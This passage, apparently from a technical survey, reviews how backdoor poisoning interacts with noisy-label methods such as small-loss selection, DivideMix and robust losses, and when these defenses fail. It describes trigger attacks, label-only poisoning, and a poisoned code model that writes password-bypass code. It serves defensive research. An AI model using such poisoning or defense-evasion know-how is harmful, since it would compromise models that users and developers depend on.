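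The control with ordinary features doesn't resolve this, because it restored the labels and the milder augmentation together. Blended and WaNet change the whole image, so cropping cannot remove their triggers, but recoloring and blurring may still weaken them. With cross-entropy, these two attacks kept somewhat higher success rates than BadNets, possibly because traces of their triggers survived. The full procedure worked equally well with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2 and BYOL, but both normally rely on strong augmentation too.

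Huang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defense. They optimized a trigger that could cover the whole image so that poisoned images would form a separate cluster in the features of a self-supervised network. When they trained a new network with the full procedure, the attack success rate was only 1 percent. They suggest that the trigger was tailored to the first network's features and did not carry over to the second.

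Either the missing labels or damage to the trigger from augmentation could explain why the poisoned images lie near their true classes. Researchers could test this by adding the trigger after augmentation, so that both variations of a poisoned image contain it intact. If the poisoned images still lay near their true classes, the missing labels would be the better explanation. If they formed their own cluster, the better explanation would be damage to the trigger.

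Features pretrained on another dataset avoid this problem, because they come from images without the trigger. Abad and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on other datasets in which 0.5 to 2 percent of the images were poisoned. When they froze all of AlexNet except its last layer, the attack success rate was close to zero. The network began to learn the backdoor once they unfroze all of its fully connected layers.

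However, ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet learned the backdoor even though their convolutional layers were frozen. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, enlarging the patch from 6 to 8 percent of the image's width raised the attack's success rate on ResNet from 40 to over 90 percent. These networks had trainable batch normalization layers, which can rescale existing features and may have made some features respond to the patch. The pretrained features may also have responded to bright squares from the start. Abad and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's resistance has to do with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

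Frozen features may therefore make a backdoor harder to learn, but not impossible. This fits Seddik and Seddik's earlier finding that networks with frozen features need a stronger trigger. In their model, a squared feature perpendicular to the trigger gets no weight because it has the same distribution in poisoned and clean samples, so only the linear part can learn the trigger.

### Simple patterns and easily detected ones

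If simplicity makes a trigger fast to learn, a complicated trigger should be slower than a simple one of equal strength. Tests of WaNet by Huang and colleagues come close to this comparison, though they measured attack success and not learning speed. WaNet creates its warp from a square grid of random displacements, which it stretches to the size of the image. A coarse grid bends the image smoothly, while a fine grid shifts neighboring pixels in different directions. On the ImageNet subset, with the nominal strength of the warp fixed, the finer grids worked much better:

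| Grid size | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 7% | 78% |
| 32 × 32 | 15% | 78% |
| 128 × 128 | 92% | 81% |
| 224 × 224 | 96% | 81% |

Each grid point needs a horizontal and a vertical displacement, so the coarsest warp takes 32 numbers to describe and the finest takes about 100,000. The trigger with the longest description was therefore the most effective. The finest warp may be more visible at the same nominal strength, but it still succeeded 80 percent of the time at 0.4 times that strength.

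A likely explanation is that a smoothly warped photograph still looks like an ordinary one, while a fine warp leaves a grainy texture that small filters can detect anywhere in the image. If so, the simplicity that matters is how easily a network can detect the trigger, rather than how briefly a person could describe it.

The background also affects how well a trigger works. Abad and colleagues put square patches in the corners of handwritten digits. White patches were effective if they were large enough, but black ones had low success rates because the background was already black. The two patches are equally simple, but a black one leaves the image almost unchanged, so the poisoned sample is effectively just mislabeled.

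Networks may also use only the easiest part of a complicated trigger. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) introduces a method for finding a small part of an image that a trained network's prediction depends on. For the BadNets and Dynamic attacks, this part revealed the trigger. The researchers then poisoned training data with only the parts of the triggers that the networks had used, and tested the new networks with the original triggers. They concluded that networks use the simplest clues in a trigger, and that whatever the trigger looks like, its link to the label is much simpler than the natural links between images and labels.

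This supports the feature-simplicity explanation, and it could account for why networks learn attacks early even when the triggers look complicated. But the method, like Shah and colleagues' experiments, shows only what networks rely on after training, not what they learned first.

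## Selecting low-loss samples and stopping early on poisoned data

Many methods for noisy labels treat the samples a network fits first as correctly labeled and discard or relabel the rest. These methods can remove the backdoor if the network fits the poisoned samples late, but if it fits them first, the methods keep the poisoned samples and discard difficult clean ones.

### One selection step

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and the rest have correct labels. If the network has fit all the poisoned images first, the 45,000 images with the lowest loss include all 5,000 of them. Keeping only those 45,000 images raises the poisoned share from 10 to 11.1 percent, and keeping only the 25,000 with the lowest loss raises it to 20 percent. A stricter cut, which is the cautious choice for noisy labels, therefore increases the poisoned share here.

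| Share of images kept | Poisoned share if fit first | Poisoned share if fit last |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 98% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Selecting low-loss samples can fail even when the network fits the poisoned images last. A 2 percent cut removes only 1,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images, so the user needs to know roughly how many samples are bad.

When the poisoned images have the lowest loss, every discarded image is clean. The discarded images are the hardest for the network to learn, such as unusual views or objects that resemble another class. Small-loss selection also discards hard clean images when the data has ordinary label noise. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tries to recover correctly labeled but difficult samples from the high-loss part by tracking how the network's predictions change during training.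 That could restore some of the discarded clean images, but it would not remove poisoned ones from the low-loss part.

The failure can also be hard to notice. Suppose another 10,000 images are mislabeled, and a user who knows this keeps the 80 percent of images with the lowest loss. If the network fits the poisoned images first and the mislabeled ones last, this selection removes exactly the 10,000 mislabeled images. Accuracy on ordinary test images should improve, while the poisoned share of the training data rises to 12.5 percent.

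### Iterative trimmed loss

Shen and Sanghavi repeat the selection step several times. Their goal is to find a subset of a fixed size and a model that together give the lowest total loss. An exact search is too expensive, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Train a network on all the samples.
2. Rank the whole dataset by current loss and keep a fixed fraction with the lowest loss.
3. Train a new network on those samples from random starting weights.
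4. Return to step 2.

A discarded sample can return in a later round because step 2 always ranks the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 30 percent random label errors, this procedure raised test accuracy from 74 to 88 percent, close to the 91 percent of a network trained only on the correctly labeled samples.

Repeating the selection tends to reinforce the first round's result. If the first round removes most of the poisoned images, the next network trains on few triggers and predicts the true classes of the poisoned images, which gives their false labels a high loss. If the first round keeps the poisoned images, the next network learns the trigger again. It also never trains on the discarded clean images, so their loss is likely to stay high.

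The convergence proofs by Shen and Sanghavi don't rule out the second outcome. They cover linear regression and related models in which the bad samples have wrong outputs but unaltered inputs. Such samples conflict with the clean ones, whereas a neural network can fit both the clean images and the trigger.

Their method cut the attack success rate to 1.3 percent or less in the backdoor experiment, but this was a favorable case because the network fit the 250 poisoned images late. Each round discarded 2 percent of the dataset, or 1,000 images, which was four times the number poisoned. At least 750 of the discarded images were therefore clean, yet accuracy on clean test images fell by at most about half a percentage point.

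*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) independently tested trimmed loss on CIFAR-10. The attacks put a small patch on 250, 500 or 1,000 images of one class and labeled them as another. Trimmed loss was less effective against them than the paper's own method, which divides the data into groups such that training on one does not help the network learn another, then uses a vote among the groups to find the clean ones. The paper attributes this to trimmed loss removing the same small number of samples in every round. With 1,000 poisoned images, for example, a 2 percent cut would remove them all only if it removed no clean images.

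### Early stopping

Shen and Sanghavi stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully only in the fifth. Without early stopping, the defense performed poorly. By the end of training, the network has fit the poisoned samples too. Stopping early allows the losses to be measured while they are still lower on the clean samples.

Early stopping can also be a defense by itself. When some training labels are wrong, a network that stops before it memorizes the errors often classifies new images better than a fully trained one. Zhu and colleagues found that short training runs also weakened many of the backdoors in their language models.

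When a network learns backdoor samples before clean ones, stopping early preserves the backdoor. In the BadNets experiment by Li and colleagues, stopping after two epochs, when the loss on poisoned samples was already near zero, would have produced a poor classifier with a working backdoor. That early point would also be the worst time to select low-loss samples, because the loss on poisoned samples would then be furthest below the loss on clean ones.

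Practitioners often make this worse by holding out part of the training data and stopping when accuracy on it peaks. With random label errors, this method works even if the held-out labels are equally noisy, because memorizing one wrong label does not help predict another. But held-out poisoned images share the trigger with those in the training set. If 10 percent of the held-out images are poisoned, learning the backdoor raises the measured accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, so the peak comes after the network has learned it. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, the gain is at most half a point and would have little effect on the choice of stopping point.

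### Co-teaching

Co-teaching and DivideMix are widely used methods for noisy labels, but no one appears to have published a direct test of either on backdoored data. The way they select samples suggests how they would behave, but experiments could show something different.

A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. Once it has memorized a wrong label, that sample has a low loss and passes every later selection. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) calls this confirmation bias. Co-teaching reduces it by training two networks at once. In each batch, each network trains on the samples that have the lowest loss in the other. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to make different mistakes. If only one network has memorized a wrong label, it passes that sample to the other network, so the sample does not directly reinforce the first network's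 mistake.

If both networks fit the poisoned samples late, each should exclude most of them from the other's training data, but if both fit them first, each selects them for the other. Different starting weights offer little protection because both networks can learn the same trigger from the same images, in which case their agreement about a label shows only that the label is easy to learn.

Selecting low-loss samples within each batch assumes that every batch contains the same share of wrong labels, which is a problem even when the network fits the poisoned samples late. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) calls this kind of selection efficient but inaccurate for that reason. Ranking the whole dataset is more accurate but requires an extra pass through the network in every epoch. As a compromise, the paper's method selects within batches but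 uses a single threshold for the whole dataset.

The assumption matters for backdoors because a few hundred poisoned samples can be enough to implant one. Suppose 10 percent of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and training drops the 13 highest-loss samples from every batch of 128. A batch contains 12.8 poisoned samples on average, but the number typically varies by three or four. Even if every poisoned sample had a higher loss than every clean one, about 500 poisoned samples would remain in each epoch because some batches contain more than 13.

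These 500 would make up about 1 percent of the samples used in the epoch. Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent succeeded, although those tests used the same images in every epoch. If the network began to learn the trigger, the loss of all the poisoned samples would fall, and more of them would pass.

### DivideMix

DivideMix also trains two networks, but it removes suspicious labels and keeps the images. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

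1. Both networks train on all the recorded labels for ten epochs, the *warm-up*.
2. Before each later epoch, the program fits a mixture of two bell curves to one network's losses. For each sample, it calculates the probability w that the sample belongs to the curve with the lower average loss.
3. Samples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabeled. The other network trains on this division.
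4. For a labeled sample, the training target is w times the recorded label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction. For an unlabeled sample, it is the average prediction of both networks.
5. The program makes these targets more decisive, then blends pairs of images and their targets.

For example, suppose 80 percent of the samples belong to a curve with an average loss of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 20 percent to a curve with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A poisoned image with a loss of 0.01 then has a w above 0.99, so it keeps its false label almost unchanged. A difficult clean image with a loss of 0.5 has a w of about 0.05, so it loses its correct label.

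If the networks fit the poisoned samples late, DivideMix could work better than discarding those samples. An image of a dog with a trigger and the label "airplane" would fall in the high-loss group, and DivideMix would drop its label. Both networks would probably predict "dog", and training on that prediction would teach them that the trigger does not change the class.

If the networks learn the trigger first, the same step can restore false labels. Some poisoned images may still have a high loss and lose their labels, but both networks could recognize the trigger and predict "airplane" again.

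The timing of the first division could matter a great deal. If the program fits the two curves when the poisoned loss is near zero and the clean loss is still high, the low-loss curve might contain only the 5,000 poisoned images. Every labeled image would then have the label "airplane", and all 45,000 clean images would be unlabeled. A ten-epoch warm-up makes this less likely, since many clean images have a low loss by then. DivideMix also has a term that discourages the networks from assigning most images to one class.

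Li, Socher and Hoi found a related problem with ordinary label errors. When they gave 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 samples the label of a similar class, such as "horse" for a deer, the network quickly became overconfident during warm-up. Most losses were then close to zero, so the two curves could not separate correct labels from wrong ones. Penalizing confident predictions spread the losses out again. But when poisoned samples have some of the lowest losses, a wider spread would make them look more reliable.

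DivideMix might still resist some backdoors for reasons unrelated to its selection rule. Blending a poisoned image with another image weakens its trigger, and cropping can remove a small patch. A test of the selection rule would therefore need to record both the number of poisoned samples that keep their labels in each epoch and the final attack success rate. Running BadNets at poisoning rates of 0.5 and 10 percent would probably cover both learning orders.

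### Treating the lowest losses as suspect

Li and colleagues reverse the usual rule and treat the samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, only 26 percent of the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss were poisoned, because the loss on many clean samples had also fallen close to zero.

Li and colleagues keep the clean loss from falling that far. If the loss drops below a threshold of 0.5, the training program reverses the gradient step and raises the loss again. They explain that poisoned samples still get below the threshold because their loss falls much faster. With this threshold, the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss were all poisoned on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well.

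Identifying some of the poisoned samples without error is not enough to remove the backdoor. The table shows the results of the different ways Li and colleagues used the isolated samples on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the images poisoned by BadNets.

| Samples isolated | What the researchers did next | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 100% | 85.4% |
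| 1% | Discarded them and trained a new network | 100% | 85.2% |
| 20% | Discarded them and trained a new network | 11% | 86.0% |
| 1% | Unlearned them | 3% | 86.1% |

Discarding 1 percent of the dataset removed 500 poisoned images and left 4,500. Discarding 20 percent removed far more poisoned images, but at least half of the 10,000 discarded images were clean. Unlearning raises the loss on the 500 isolated images during the last 20 epochs while continuing to lower it on the others. All the poisoned images share a trigger, so weakening its link to the target label for 500 of them weakens it for the rest. Across ten attacks, the full method cut the average attack success rate from 98 to 8 percent.

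Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) obtained less consistent results with the same method in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, and ran each of eight attacks five times. The average attack success rate was 0.4 percent for BadNets but 60 percent for WaNet, against which the defense worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. WaNet samples also separated late from clean ones in the mutual-information measurements described earlier, so the network may not always have fit them early enough.

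In these tests, the method also lowered the accuracy of networks trained on clean data, from 95 to 83 percent on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had reported a drop of less than one percentage point. When a dataset contains no poisoned samples, the samples with the lowest loss are easy clean images, and unlearning them can damage the classifier. If a network fits the poisoned samples late, the method could cause the same damage and also leave the backdoor in place.

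### Keeping high-loss or uncertain samples

Choosing high-loss samples does not reliably avoid poisoned data either. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 by choosing the 100 samples in each class with the highest loss during the first five epochs. Under BadNets, 67.0 percent of the samples chosen from the target class were clean, compared with 66.7 percent for a random choice. When the attacker had changed only the labels, 69 percent were clean, compared with 83 percent for a random choice. Together with the 26 percent result from Li and colleagues, this shows that loss alone does not reliably identify either clean or poisoned samples.

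A mostly clean selection may still contain too many poisoned samples to repair a network. Several defenses make this repair with a small set of trusted samples. Zeng and colleagues tested one on traffic signs with 1,000 such samples. When 8 of the 1,000 were poisoned, the attack success rate after the repair rose from 13 to 82 percent.

*META-SIFT* instead measures the loss on samples that a network has not trained on. A network trained only on clean images has not learned to link the trigger to the target label, so its loss on poisoned samples is high, even if it would have learned them quickly. The method searches for a split of the data in which training on one part gives the highest loss on the other. Zeng and colleagues report that it selected entirely clean samples under a wide range of attacks, including ones that changed only labels.

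Zhao and Wressnegger select samples by uncertainty instead of loss. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the network's prediction, which is low when the network is confident. They rescale this entropy within each epoch, add it up over 40 epochs, and keep the samples with the highest totals. These include many difficult clean images, which are the most informative for training a new network.

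A poisoned sample can have high loss but low entropy. This happens if random cropping removes the trigger from a dog image labeled "airplane" and the network confidently classifies the image as a dog. A rule that keeps high-loss samples would select this image, while one that keeps uncertain samples would discard it. This may partly explain why entropy worked better, although the two studies also differ in how many samples they kept and how long they tracked them.

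Summing entropy over many epochs was essential. Entropy from a single epoch occasionally gave an almost clean selection, but more often it let many poisoned samples through, especially late in training, when the network's predictions were confident for both clean and poisoned samples. Cumulative entropy still let some WaNet samples through, so Zhao and Wressnegger added a warm-up period and a step that further lowers the network's confidence on samples where it is already low.

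With these additions, the method kept between 54 and 58 percent of CIFAR-10. At most 0.54 percent of the selected samples were poisoned, or about 150 images, compared with 2,500 in the full dataset. The average attack success rate across the eight attacks was 1.8 percent, and accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged. But the method depends on the network becoming confident about the poisoned samples early. If the network remained uncertain about them, the method would tend to select them over easy clean images.

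### Backdoors made only from wrong labels

An attacker can also create a backdoor without putting a trigger in any training image. FLIP, an attack described in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), first trains networks on data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change. It then chooses false labels for clean images so that training on them changes a network's weights in a similar way. In one test, 1,500 false labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify as deer 99.7 percent of truck images that had a faint wave pattern.

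Small-loss selection can remove most of the altered samples, which look like ordinary mislabeled ones, but it also discards many clean samples. Dey and Islam ranked all the training samples by their loss in a network trained on the false labels. A randomly chosen altered sample had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one 89 percent of the time in the truck-to-deer attack, and 76 percent of the time in a similar dog-to-cat attack. Removing 90 percent of the altered samples this way would also have removed 14,382 clean images in the first attack and 29,393 in the second. Removing the same share by checking the labels against features from a network trained without those labels would have removed only 69 and 2,082 clean images.

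Dey and Islam took the losses from a fully trained network, so this is not a fair test of trimmed loss with early stopping. Even at that stage, though, the altered samples tended to have higher losses than clean ones. A defense against the reversal, which would discard the lowest-loss samples, would therefore leave most of the altered samples in the training data.

Their experiments also show that a better ranking does not always give a safer network. In the dog-to-cat attack, they compared their own check with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, using the same frozen features for both. Confident Learning ranked an altered sample above a clean one slightly more often, 95.9 percent of the time compared with 95.1 percent. But when they removed 2,728 images with each method and trained a new network on the rest, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time with Confident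 Learning and 26 percent with their own check. The ranking score covers the whole dataset, but removal affects only the top-ranked samples, and Confident Learning had placed fewer altered samples there.

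## Robust losses and methods built for both noise and backdoors

A robust loss keeps every sample in the training set but adjusts how much each one affects the weight updates, so it needs no estimate of how many labels are wrong. Most robust losses still rely on the network fitting wrong labels late. Some newer defenses avoid relying on this by using a few trusted images or a second, smaller model.

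### Generalized cross-entropy

Let p be the probability that the network gives to a sample's recorded label. Cross-entropy, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the samples that the network gets most wrong have the strongest influence. Mean absolute error, 1 − p, never exceeds 1. It is robust to wrong labels in theory, but networks trained with it often learn too little. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

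(1 − p^q) / q.

At q = 1 this is mean absolute error, and as q approaches zero it becomes cross-entropy.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of generalized cross-entropy is −p^(q−1), which is p^q times as large. The gradient of p with respect to the weights is the same for both losses, so generalized cross-entropy multiplies each sample's cross-entropy gradient by p^q.

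The table shows the effect for q = 0.7. A sample's "pull" is how strongly it pushes up the network's output for its recorded label. Under cross-entropy, the pull is 1 − p.

| Probability of recorded label | Pull, cross-entropy | Factor p^0.7 | Pull, generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

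Suppose 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and the network gives each false label a probability of 0.01 and each clean label 0.99. Under cross-entropy, the pulls of the poisoned images add up to about half those of the clean ones, although there are 199 times as many clean images. Under the generalized loss, they add up to only 2 percent. The generalized loss therefore pushes the network much less toward learning the trigger late in training.

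If the network has fit the poisoned images first, the same factor shrinks the clean images' gradients more than the poisoned ones'. When the probability is 0.9 for the poisoned labels and 0.3 for the clean labels, the poisoned images keep 93 percent of their gradient and the clean images keep 43 percent. Nothing in the loss lowers a false label's probability once it has risen.

The loss also does not affect which group gets ahead at the start. An untrained network gives every label about the same probability, so the factor is the same for all samples. It only shortens the first step, so the first-step threshold in the linear model stays the same. After that, the loss tends to preserve the lead of whichever group is ahead.

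Results on ordinary label noise show a similar limit. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent label noise. When the errors were random, generalized cross-entropy raised test accuracy from 68 to 87 percent. When the errors were between particular pairs of classes, it lowered accuracy from 75 to 59 percent. The loss may have preserved the influence of these errors on training because they are easier to fit, but it may also have kept the network from learning some classes properly.

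### The early-learning regularizer

Liu, Razavian and colleagues use the network's own early predictions to resist wrong labels. For each image they keep a target t, a set of class probabilities computed from the network's past outputs, and add a term to the cross-entropy loss:

λ log(1 − p·t).

Here p is the full set of current probabilities, p·t measures its agreement with the target, and λ sets the strength of the term. Because training lowers the loss, the term rewards agreement with earlier predictions. Its contribution to the gradient for class c is λ times

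p_c (p·t − t_c) / (1 − p·t).

This is negative for the class that dominates the target, so training raises the network's output for that class.

For example, suppose a dog is labeled "airplane" in a two-class problem, and both the network and the target give "dog" a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy pulls the prediction toward "airplane" with a strength of 0.9, while the added term pulls it toward "dog" with a strength of 0.4λ. With λ = 2, the net pull toward "airplane" drops to 0.1.

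Now suppose the dog carries a trigger, and the network and the target both assign "airplane" a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy pulls toward "airplane" with a strength of only 0.1, because the network has almost fit the label. The added term pulls the same way and raises the total to 0.9, so it would strengthen a backdoor that the network had already learned.

The added term would probably do little harm to learning on the clean images. If the network's prediction for an image is still uncertain, the image's target is nearly uniform and the added term is close to zero, so cross-entropy can keep training the network toward the correct label. The classifier would then be accurate but have a firmly established backdoor.

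Liu, Razavian and colleagues state that their method assumes the early targets do not yet fit the wrong labels. The prediction for poisoned data is an inference from the gradient. No one appears to have published a test of the regularizer on a backdoor attack.

### A test with 100 poisoned images

Li, Xia and colleagues tested robust losses on backdoors. Their own dynamics-aware loss starts as generalized cross-entropy and steadily raises the parameter q during training, because networks usually learn correctly labeled samples before mislabeled ones. In their label-noise experiments, q rose from 0.8 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6 to 1.5 on CIFAR-100. If a sample's label has a probability of 0.01, its gradient under generalized cross-entropy with q = 1.5 is a thousandth of its gradient under ordinary cross-entropy. Once q passes 1, the loss adds a term that rewards confidence in the class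 the network currently predicts.

For the backdoor test, they added a trigger to 100 randomly chosen training images, 0.2 percent of the dataset, and gave them all the target label. They tested two triggers, one local and one global. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Dataset and trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Dynamics-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
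| CIFAR-10, global | 68% | 39% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, local | 96% | 99% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, global | 49% | 29% | 17% |

The robust losses cost about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two or three on CIFAR-100.

Generalized cross-entropy almost eliminated the local trigger's effect on CIFAR-10 but gave no protection against it on CIFAR-100. The difference may come from q, which worked best against label noise at 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. If the backdoor test used the same values, the loss downweighted poorly fit samples less on CIFAR-100. The size of the target class may also matter. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, so the poisoned images made up about 17 percent of those with the target label, compared with 2 percent on CIFAR-10.

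Li, Xia and colleagues attribute the success of their loss to the small number of poisoned images, which they say makes the network learn the trigger late. They did not measure this directly, since they did not plot the poisoned samples' loss, but it agrees with the other evidence on poisoning rates. With batches of 128, the network saw a poisoned image in only about one batch in four. In the linear model with S² = 4, a trigger would need a strength of 63 to be learned first at this poisoning rate, compared with 12 at a rate of 5 percent.

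The test therefore covers the conditions where a noise-robust loss should work best. If the network learned the trigger first, raising q would increasingly protect the false labels, and the confidence term would reward predicting the target label.

### Robust losses at higher poisoning rates

No one seems to have directly tested generalized cross-entropy on an ordinary image network with 5 or 10 percent of the data poisoned. The closest image experiment, by Huang and colleagues, used several robust losses, but most of the protection came from self-supervised features.

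Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, used generalized cross-entropy to deliberately learn a backdoor in text. They attached a small classifier, called a honeypot, to the first layer of the pretrained text model RoBERTa and trained it on film reviews, 5 percent of which were poisoned with a trigger word. As they raised q from 0.1 to 0.7, the honeypot learned the poisoned samples faster and its loss on the clean ones rose. Very large values of q made training unstable.

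The factor p^q is never above 1, so the loss cannot have directly increased the poisoned samples' gradients. It reduced the clean samples' gradients more, so they competed less with the trigger. Adam, which Tang and colleagues used in their initial experiments, may also have helped. It rescales gradients, which largely undoes an overall reduction but preserves a change in the balance between the two groups.

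The honeypot also helps explain why studies of language models disagree about learning order. Zhu and colleagues found that RoBERTa usually learned the task before the trigger. Tang and colleagues found that features from RoBERTa's lower layers make a trigger easy to detect but contain little of the meaning needed to classify a review. A small classifier that receives only those features can therefore learn the trigger first, even if the whole model would learn it later.

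*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied models that write or repair computer code, with up to 5 percent of the training data poisoned. In one attack, a meaningless tag in the request made the model write code that lets an intruder bypass a password check. The paper reports that the models learned the main task first and became sensitive to triggers later, which should favor a robust loss. Yet generalized cross-entropy was either unstable or failed to fit the clean samples fully. The paper's proposed loss, which relies more on the model's own predictions as training proceeds, did better. Poisoning 5 percent of the training data therefore does not by itself make a pretrained model learn the backdoor before the main task.

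### Separate checks for weak and strong backdoors

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) designed a defense to work whether the network learns poisoned samples before or after clean ones. In their plots, poisoned samples have lower losses than clean ones under a strong attack, but clean samples have lower losses when the attacker also adds *cover samples*, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover samples contradict the link between the trigger and the target label, as correctly labeled samples with the same feature did in the linear model.

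The defense needs ten trusted clean images per class. It trains on these alone for five epochs, then applies two checks to the rest of the data:

- The label check averages the network's features for each class's trusted images. It assigns every training image to one of these averages by similarity, while keeping the classes roughly equal in size. The network trains only on images whose assigned class matches their recorded label.
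- The distance check compares each image's features with those of trusted images that have the same label. An image far from all of them gets a negative weight, so training raises its loss until the network no longer predicts its label.

The label check should catch a dog labeled "airplane" as long as the network still classifies it as a dog. Once the network has learned the trigger, the distance check should catch the image if poisoned images form a group far from real airplanes.

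Guo and colleagues tested both checks, separately and together, on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each method detected. It also includes the method by Li, Koren and colleagues for comparison, which in this test isolated the 5 percent of samples with the lowest loss after ten epochs.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Lowest loss | Label check | Distance check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
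| Corner pattern | 5% | 95% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Corner pattern | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended, with cover samples | 5% | 0% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Blended, with cover samples | 0.3% | 0% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 93% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Clean-label | 0.3% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 93% |

The lowest-loss column gives evidence about learning order. A random choice would find 5 percent of the poisoned samples. Low loss identified nearly all of them at a poisoning rate of 5 percent without cover samples, but it did worse than chance in the other four cases. When Guo and colleagues used no defense, the corner pattern at the 0.3 percent rate still succeeded on 99 percent of test images, much like Shen and Sanghavi's late-learned watermarks. Low loss worked better on Imagenette, where it still found 43 percent of the samples with the corner pattern at the 0.3 percent rate.

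The two checks do not divide the attacks as neatly as their design suggests. The label check missed 95 percent of the rare corner-pattern samples, even though they were not among the first samples an ordinary network fit. It stops working once the network has learned the trigger, even if the network learned the clean images first. It also cannot detect a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct. The distance check, meant for strong attacks, detected nearly all samples of the blended attack at 5 percent and failed only at 0.3 percent.

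Together, the checks kept the attack success rate below 2 percent in all these tests, with clean accuracy above 90 percent. They also worked against four other attacks, including WaNet, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. With only one trusted image per class, the network still didn't learn the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 92 to 87 percent because the method rejected more clean images. Without the rule that keeps classes equal in size, accuracy fell to 16 percent and the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues announce an attack tailored to their defense but report no results for one. Such an attack might try to keep poisoned images close to the target class while the network learns their labels.

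### Splitting the dataset adaptively

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, also start from ten trusted images per class. They divide the data into a clean pool, whose labels the network uses, and a polluted pool, whose images it uses without labels. The division changes throughout training:

1. For 60 epochs, the clean pool grows slowly from the trusted images. Every five epochs, its quota rises by ten images per class, chosen for their low loss.
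2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool contains the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, a further test adds difficult clean images to the pool.

In the early stages, the network trains on few false labels, so it has little chance to learn the trigger. Poisoned images keep a high loss even if ordinary training would have fit them immediately, so small-loss selection becomes safer. But difficult clean images also have a high loss, and without them the network reached only about 80 percent accuracy.

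The third stage separates these groups by how fast the network learns them. The program copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels. The loss drops almost to zero on poisoned images but falls much less on difficult clean ones. The program moves the images with the smallest drop into the clean pool, then discards the copy so that the trigger doesn't enter the final network. This stage detects poisoned samples through the same fast learning that makes small-loss selection fail.

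At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, or a quarter of the target class for the clean-label attack, the method reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99 to 1 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Results were similar on traffic signs and an ImageNet subset. An attack designed to make poisoned and clean losses fall at similar speeds succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time, perhaps because its trigger did not transfer well from the attacker's network to the defended one.

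The method still worked against all four attacks tested when three of the 100 trusted images were poisoned. With four poisoned, it stopped BadNets and WaNet, but Blend and the clean-label attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Trusted images from ImageNet could replace those from CIFAR-10 after some preliminary training. The method failed when the clean pool grew too quickly, because many poisoned images entered before the network could recognize them.

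The method also seems to depend on a fairly strong backdoor. When Guo and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 0.3 percent of the data poisoned by the corner pattern, it put only 12 percent of the poisoned images in the polluted pool. With cover samples, it put 39 percent there at a poisoning rate of 5 percent and 33 percent at 0.3 percent. The pool held about half the dataset, so a random split would have caught more of the poisoned images. Their description of the settings differs from the original in that the clean pool grows more slowly, which may have affected the results. Still, the third stage is a likely cause. If one epoch is too short for the copy to learn a rare or contradictory trigger, the loss on poisoned images barely falls, so they look like difficult clean images.

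### A small model that absorbs the trigger

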